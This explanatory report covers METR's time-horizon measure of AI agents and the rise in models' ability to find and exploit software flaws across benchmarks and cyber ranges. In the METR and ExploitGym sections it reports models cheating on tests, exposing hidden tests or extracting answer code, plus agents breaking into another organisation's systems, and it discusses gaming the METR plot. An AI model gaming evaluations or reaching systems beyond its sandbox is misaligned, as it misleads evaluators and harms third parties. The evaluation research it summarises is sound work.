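Scores on SWE-bench and HumanEval can't be compared with each other, so neither test shows how fast models have improved over many years. METR's time horizon puts models on a single scale. It measures each task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person.

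The current public version, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as a question about a programming language's syntax, take a few seconds. Speeding up a financial program by rewriting parts of it to run on a graphics processor takes about eight hours, and the hardest tasks take about 30 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR turns these tasks into a single number for each model. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimates the length of tasks that don't have reliable timings.

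An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks for cheating. Next, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the agent's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the model would have a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

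The curve describes an average over tasks of similar length, but results on individual tasks vary a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not agents, which usually finish several times faster.

The people METR hires are new to each project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to less than two hours of work by an experienced member of the team.

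### From two seconds to a working week

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months later. METR's time horizon estimates start at two seconds, for GPT-2.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Lee |
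| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 2 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week, on a newer set of tasks | Faisal |

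METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and the tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, or seven months, which is about 3.6-fold growth a year. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The 89-day figure is equivalent to about 17-fold growth a year. The newest figure, which Faisal takes from the news site The Information, is 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

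Forecasters underestimated this pace. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The result was about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, with weeks still left in the year.

### How much of the trend could be an error?

The human times are a weak point. METR has to guess some of them, treats them all as exact, and ignores people who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be about 5 or about 28 hours.

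The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short for a typical expert, and the real growth would be faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

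The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. That shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Successive doublings of the time horizon may also represent unequal improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks of 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks of two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

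Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 falls in that easy stretch, so it overstates how much the models improved. The growth from o1 to Opus 4.6 doesn't have this problem. Over those 14 months, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours, doubling about every three and a half months. Even at the low end of METR's range for Opus 4.6, about five hours, the doubling time is under five months.

Developers could also train models on tasks like METR's. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of METR's tasks between one minute and 16 hours long come from a collection called HCAST, whose published paper describes each task. By the post's count, only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, and most HCAST tasks of about that length are security challenges or machine-learning problems. A company could buy similar tasks from a vendor without seeing METR's own. Training on them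 would inflate both the measured level of skill and its trend, because a model could improve faster on these kinds of work than on programming in general. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which protects their answers but does not prevent developers from training models on similar ones.

Cheating has made some measurements hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Cheating mainly makes a single model's level uncertain, but it could distort the trend if newer models cheat more and reviewers miss it.

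### Running out of long tasks

To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the results put almost no upper limit on its ability. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from about five hours to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to eight or 20. METR lowered that estimate to about 12 hours after correcting a statistical mistake.

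In May 2026, METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

Longer tasks are expensive to create. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off work. Long tasks are also harder to define. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could do what one person does alone in three years, or it might mean much more.

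METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and found that the exponential trend continues. But most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates, according to Faisal. The measured time horizon of about a working week is therefore good evidence that horizons kept growing past 12 hours, but weaker evidence of how far they grew.

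### The gap between tidy and messy work

METR's original tasks state exactly what the agent has to do, and a computer checks the result. Real requests are often vaguer. A manager might ask a programmer to make a website feel faster, without saying which pages matter or how much slower the rest may become. METR found early on that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

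For the November update, METR asked models to do work of this kind by designing new tests of AI ability. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are still improving at this. A year earlier, METR had rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable trend.

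Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard expected of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest claim about this gap. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts.

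The size of this gap is uncertain, partly because METR did not measure the longer horizons directly. Naam's comparison estimates them from each model's score on Epoch AI's index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible requests. If a fifth of the tasks that employees assign can't be completed as stated, even a perfect programmer would succeed no more than 80% of the time at any length. Similarly, METR says that if 2% of its own tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

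Models clearly perform worse on messy tasks. Naam's data suggest that they also improve more slowly on such tasks, but four months of data from one company are too little to establish this. METR's design task suggests otherwise, since the best model went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year.

### How much of this comes from training on code?

The best evidence comes from experiments that change one thing at a time. Codex's HumanEval score came largely from further training on Python, and removing standalone programs from a later model's training data roughly halved its score. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real projects, reinforcement learning nearly doubled DeepSWE's score.

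No such experiment exists for the rise from 33% to 94% on that benchmark, or for the growth of the time horizon from seconds to days. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, developers changed model size, pretraining data, the amount of reinforcement learning, the length of reasoning and the tools that agents use. They published too little about the leading models for outsiders to separate these effects.

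In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. Developers had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, and progress sped up without any very large jumps. This is consistent with reinforcement learning making an important but gradual contribution, but the speedup could equally reflect larger pretraining runs during the same period.

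METR has also found exponential growth in time horizons outside software, although their lengths differ widely between subjects. Some of the improvement in programming is therefore probably part of a general improvement that training on code alone doesn't explain. The size of that part is unknown, because the same models also received more training in mathematics and science, and training on code may have helped with other subjects.

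## How good have the models become at finding and exploiting software flaws?

In 2021, Codex never found flaws better or faster than basic scanning tools. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into a working attack without expert guidance. The evidence of progress is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws, because companies began spending much more on finding them just as the models improved. Researchers know little about how well models attack networks that people are actively defending.

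### Capture-the-flag challenges

The easiest security tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which usually isolate one skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Cybench has 40 of these challenges from four professional-level competitions. According to Epoch AI, Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturated it in April 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its challenges into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's models also improved quickly on that company's challenges, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*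 (2025) reports. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because OpenAI usually counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while AISI averages over single attempts. OpenAI has since retired its challenges because its models score too close to the maximum.

AISI also uses such tasks to calculate a time horizon like METR's, but at 80% reliability and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

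AISI can't tell by how much these models beat the trends, because its tasks are too easy for them. Only six tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

### Reproducing a known flaw

Competition challenges contain deliberately planted flaws. CyberGym uses 1,507 flaws that once existed in real software. The model reads a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. The same input must not crash the repaired version, as evidence that the model triggered the right flaw. The benchmark measures whether a model understands a flaw, but not whether it could have found the flaw unaided or used it to take control of anything.

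Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 74%. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI adapted for security work.

These small gaps are weak evidence of which model is best. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. It also suspects that the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. When any flaw counts, leading models crash the program more than 95% of the time, so many of their failures may come from the test's design.

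### Building a working exploit

Making a program crash is much easier than writing a working exploit. ExploitBench measures how close a model gets to a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a description, the source code and the programmers' fix. An automatic grader looks for 16 signs of progress, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The lowest is reaching the faulty code, and the highest is running code of the model's choice, which earns full marks for that flaw. OpenAI combines the progress from five attempts.

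ExploitGym gives no partial credit. The model must run its own code on the target and bring back a secret string, and a second model checks that it used the intended flaw. The current version has 869 flaws, including 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). Researchers at UC Berkeley created the test with OpenAI and other leading AI companies, some of which now publish scores on it.

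The scores below for the two Cyber models come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI adapted for security work and released to a small group of approved customers in November 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |
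| Claude Fable 5 | not reported | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not reported | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | not reported | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | not reported | 48.5% |

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. Only an estimated 60–70% of the flaws are fully exploitable, so it succeeded on roughly 70–80% of the ones it could have exploited.

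ExploitGym scores from different months may not be comparable. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% when OpenAI released it, more than its successor's 32.1% in the table, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the successor did better when OpenAI compared the two. The successor's score in the table is probably lower because OpenAI switched to a stricter version of the test, which keeps the model offline and stops it from installing extra software. These limits make it harder to cheat and to escape from the test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that agents attempting ExploitGym had earlier broken into another organisation's systems.

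Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench came partly from memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, publicly known V8 flaw and used that to get full marks. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

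The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't show how much of the first score came from memory, because the new scores probably exclude partial progress. OpenAI describes them as rates of running arbitrary code. Comparing the two models is more informative. On flaws that neither could have memorized, Astra scored seven times as high as Sol, a much larger gap than on the original test. Astra also used two previously unreported flaws.

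SRE-Bench avoids the memory problem by using 262 tasks built from 19 privately written programs. The model gets only a program's machine instructions and has to work out what the program does, a skill that matters for attacking commercial software and analysing malware. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol and 12.5% for Claude Opus 5.

### Attacking a whole network

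One exploit is rarely enough for an attacker, so AISI also tests models on cyber ranges. The better-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to one part of the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site, although it got stuck in the office systems and never reached the industrial ones.

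AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times and never finished Cooling Tower. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference between three successes and six, but the newer Mythos Preview also did better on Cooling Tower.

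The security company Irregular runs a similar test, CyScenarioBench, in which an agent must carry out a whole operation and recover from its own mistakes, and only complete success counts. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%, Mythos Preview in 29.2%, Claude Mythos 5 in 36.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 59%. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, never succeeded. Irregular told Epoch AI that results reported by different companies are comparable, which makes this one of the better tests for comparing their models.

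### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

Exploit-writing improved most sharply with Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of the model. The company says it did not explicitly train the model for these skills.

One test began with flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mozilla had already fixed all of them in the next version. Anthropic asked each model to turn the flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and another 29 times it gained control of some of the processor's internal storage but did not run its own code.

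The 181 figure counts successful attempts, not different flaws. The exploits worked against the engine on its own, and an attacker would have to get past further protections to take over a computer through the complete browser. Still, both models worked from the same flaws, so the result measures how well they write exploits separately from how well they find flaws.

Another test combined the two skills. Anthropic ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects with roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a program accepts outside data. Each model ran once per entry point. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

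| Severity of the worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250–275 each | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 each | a handful |
| Tier 5, complete control | 0 | 10 |

All ten of the tier 5 targets were fully up to date, so the model could not have relied on old flaws that users had failed to patch. Even Mythos Preview caused a crash at fewer than one in ten entry points. It caused a little more than twice as many minor crashes as the older models, but it took complete control in ten cases, while they never did. In this test, the ability to exploit flaws improved more than the ability to find them.

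Anthropic then turned to finding new flaws, partly because a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody knew about. It gave agents a project's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability, with no further human help. Another copy of the model checked whether each report was real and important. One flaw they found was 27 years old and would let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic couldn't have known in advance which run would succeed.

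The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program that researchers have tested for years, but Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to exploit. It found another flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, but had confirmed only a small share when it published the results. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic sends the most severe reports to reviewers first, so these 198 may not represent the rest. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so outsiders could not yet check most of the claims.

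### Seven months ahead of trend

To judge how unusual the model was, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview, released in April, reached the level this trend predicted for November, putting it about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

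Many observers had nevertheless concluded that the two models were equal. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported this after AISI's first tests of GPT-5.5. The conclusion was reasonable at the time, but some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, saved before Anthropic finished training it. The version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was considerably stronger. Epoch AI plots the two versions separately, and the early one is very close to GPT-5.5.

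Both models scored near the maximum on tests such as Cybench, so those tests also could not show the difference between them. Most of the lead in Epoch AI's index comes from harder tests, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's ranges, some of which did not exist when people first compared the models.

The index measures attack much better than defence, because only one of its tests, writing rules for detecting intrusions, is explicitly about defence. The confidence interval is also wide, so the exact size of the jump in exploit-writing is uncertain. The jump itself was real, since even the lower end of the interval is three months and the Firefox test supports the same conclusion without relying on the index.

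### Have models become better at finding flaws?

When Epoch AI published its review in June 2026, it knew of no unsaturated test of how well models find flaws in source code. It looked instead at the number of flaws recorded at 21 major organisations, including some that had used Mythos Preview to check their software. The number of high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

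Those organisations had a better model, but also much more money to spend on the search. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for enough runs. So although the records show that companies found far more flaws with AI, they don't show how much of the increase came from better models.

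Mythos Preview found only one new flaw, of low severity, in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. It also raised four false alarms. Curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and several AI scanners had already examined it. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools. The earlier searches make curl a good test of whether the new model could find what older ones had missed, but they may also have left little to find. A single project is also weak evidence about software in general.

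The startup AISLE makes a stronger claim for older and cheaper models, saying that even some small open-weight ones can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This suggests that the knowledge needed to understand those flaws was already common among models. But recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large project, where thousands of files may have nothing wrong with them. A model that recognizes real flaws but also flags half the harmless files would be of little use to a maintainer.

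Anthropic's crash test partly controls for spending, because every model got one run per entry point. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes, so it was probably better at finding flaws with a similar number of attempts. The improvement is much smaller than in the Firefox exploit test. It may also partly reflect skill at triggering flaws after finding them, and the runs may have differed in length.

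The clearest practical gain was better reports. The internet company Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl both said that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at writing exploits. It concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Consistent with this, Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but did not see it find any entirely new kinds of flaw.

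Later results from Firefox suggest that newer models find flaws that older ones miss. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that earlier AI models had already searched the browser. Opus 4.6 alone had found 112 confirmed flaws. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 that Mozilla classed as high severity, and had shown that 30 known problems were worse than people had thought. OpenAI did not say how much it spent on the search or how many of the flaws an older model would have found with the same budget. Programmers also change Firefox constantly, so some of the flaws may not have existed when the older models searched it.

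Newer tests of finding flaws give mixed results. On SEC-Bench Pro, which covers 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1%. On a new OpenAI test of finding flaws in web applications without their source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3%, more than its general-purpose counterpart. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been worse than the general-purpose Sol at open-ended searches. The Hacker News reports OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.6 Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports, so part of that gap came from how it described flaws rather than how well it found them.

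### From Mythos 5 to GPT-6 Cyber

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as writing exploits. The next large jump in published results came in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on current software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws in these targets and doesn't know of a solution in advance. It gives the model a goal, such as reading protected data, and checks whether the model achieves it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.

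| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the predicted levels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The overall gain is more reliable than the gain at any one level. In one of its successes, Astra exploited a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system to run its own code on the server. Irregular estimated that each Astra success cost about a third as much as each Sol success, assuming the same price per token.

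OpenAI ran a harder test on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, both with strong protections. Its security experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it found within 12 hours a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

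Based on these tests, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's system card describes this kind of test on only one browser and one operating system, so the published results show that Astra can find and exploit such flaws on its own, but not how many other systems it could break into.

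Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In its browser test, Astra exploited the JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the protection that normally contains such an attack. The two organisations used different targets and settings, and OpenAI gave the model many helpers and more than a day to work. Their results don't contradict each other, but they show how much the model's success depends on the target and the effort.

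GPT-6 Cyber raised the scores again in November. OpenAI had it reproduce 1,724 known flaws in Linux and try to exploit them. According to Bot Mutiny, it built working exploits for 948, or 55%, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same tools. Because the flaws were already known, memory may have helped the newer model, as it did on ExploitBench, but memory can't explain its new findings in Firefox.

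In July, government testers at AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### Would the attacks work against a defended network?

AISI's two ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They have no one watching and no software for detecting or blocking intruders, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It can try one password after another or scan every machine, whereas a company's security team might notice and cut off its access within minutes. The agent also starts inside the network, so the ranges don't test whether it could break in. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, but can't say whether it would succeed against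 well-defended ones. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

Many exploit tests are also easier than real attacks. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both tell the model where the flaw is, and ExploitGym also turns off standard protections. A real attacker often has to find the flaw, get past those protections and make the exploit work reliably on machines that differ from the one used for testing.

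Some features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and a determined attacker could use more. AISI measures time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and simple tools to keep results comparable across models.

Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Breaking out of a test's setup may be a worrying skill, but it isn't the one the test is meant to measure. Graders can catch some cheating by checking how the agent got its answer, as ExploitGym's do.

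One group of Irregular's shorter challenges tests whether a model can evade detection. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at these 51% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Success rose more in two other groups, from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws and from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks. The whole set has only 22 challenges, so the evasion result rests on a few tasks, but it suggests that a model can become much better at breaking into systems without becoming better at staying hidden.

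## How much of the security skill comes from programming skill?

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws. According to Carlini and colleagues, these abilities emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws.

The strongest version of the claim is that a model needs no security training to become skilled at security. If it understands programs well enough to repair them, can reason through many steps and can work for hours without help, it would become a capable attacker even if its developer didn't want that. Any first-rate programming model would then also be first-rate at hacking.

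The evidence suggests that programming skill covers much of what a model needs to find a flaw, but that exploiting one takes more. Models with similar programming scores can differ widely in how well they exploit flaws. Outsiders can't tell how much of this difference comes from general reasoning and how much from security training, because developers publish too little about their training data.

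### What repair and attack have in common

```
void save_name(char *input, int length) {
    char name[10];
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
        name[i] = input[i];
}
```

This C function reserves space for ten characters and then copies `length` of them, however large `length` is. To spot the flaw, a programmer has to notice that the function never compares `length` with ten, and then trace where `length` comes from. The code is safe if an earlier function has already limited `length` to ten, but not if the value comes unchecked from a stranger on the internet. Running the program with an eleven-character name, under a tool that detects stray writes to memory, would confirm the flaw.

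A maintainer and an attacker both need to work through those steps. After that, their work differs.

| Question | Repair | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| How much room does the buffer have? | yes | yes |
| Can an outsider control the length? | yes | yes |
| Which input triggers the fault? | yes, to test the fix | yes |
| Should the program reject a long name or shorten it? | yes | no |
| What lies next to the buffer in memory? | no | yes |
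| Would changing it achieve anything useful? | no | yes |
| How can the attack get past the system's protections? | no | yes |

Real systems add more obstacles. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that the vulnerable code may not run in an organisation's software setup, that an attacker's input may not reach it, and that the flaw may not combine with others into a useful attack.

The 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in the video program FFmpeg shows how much ordinary programming knowledge can help in finding security flaws. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each position. The table's entries can't exceed 65,535, and FFmpeg uses that value to mean "no slice". But the counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice has the number 65,535, so FFmpeg treats an empty position as part of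 that slice and writes outside its memory. Finding and fixing this flaw both require careful reasoning about number sizes, but turning it into an attack would be much harder.

Anthropic's search method also resembled everyday debugging. Working in Claude Code, the company's general programming agent, the model typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and added debugging output when it needed more information. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete working exploit the next morning. The expertise must therefore have come from the model, but this doesn't show which part of its training produced it.

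A general improvement could even explain why exploit-writing improved so suddenly. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same chance p of completing each one:

chance of a working exploit = p^10

If a task has ten independent steps and a model has a 60% chance of success at each, its chance of completing the whole task is 0.6%. Raising the chance at each step to 90%, a 1.5-fold increase, raises the chance of completing the task to 35%, an almost 60-fold increase. Anthropic's results follow a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding and fixing flaws but had a success rate near 0% at developing exploits on its own, whereas Mythos Preview often succeeded.

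The steps in a real exploit vary in difficulty and depend on each other. Security training aimed at one difficult step could also produce a sudden jump, so the pattern fits Anthropic's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

### Do the two skills rise together?

Programming and security skill have clearly risen together over several years. Codex was weak at both, and the best current models are strong at both. The gains have also spread across companies. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI, after testing GPT-5.5, concluded that the recent progress was not limited to one model family. On AISI's narrower security tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. A secret training method at one company would be unlikely to produce this pattern, although several companies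 could have trained on security tasks independently.

Among leading models released at about the same time, the link is much weaker. OpenAI published these scores with GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 69.9% | 67.4% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (coding) | 47.5% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 50.9% |
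| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 52.6% | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| ExploitGym (exploits) | 30.3% | 42.4% | 22.0% | 28.4% | 30.4% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 12.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 62.1 | 65.7 |

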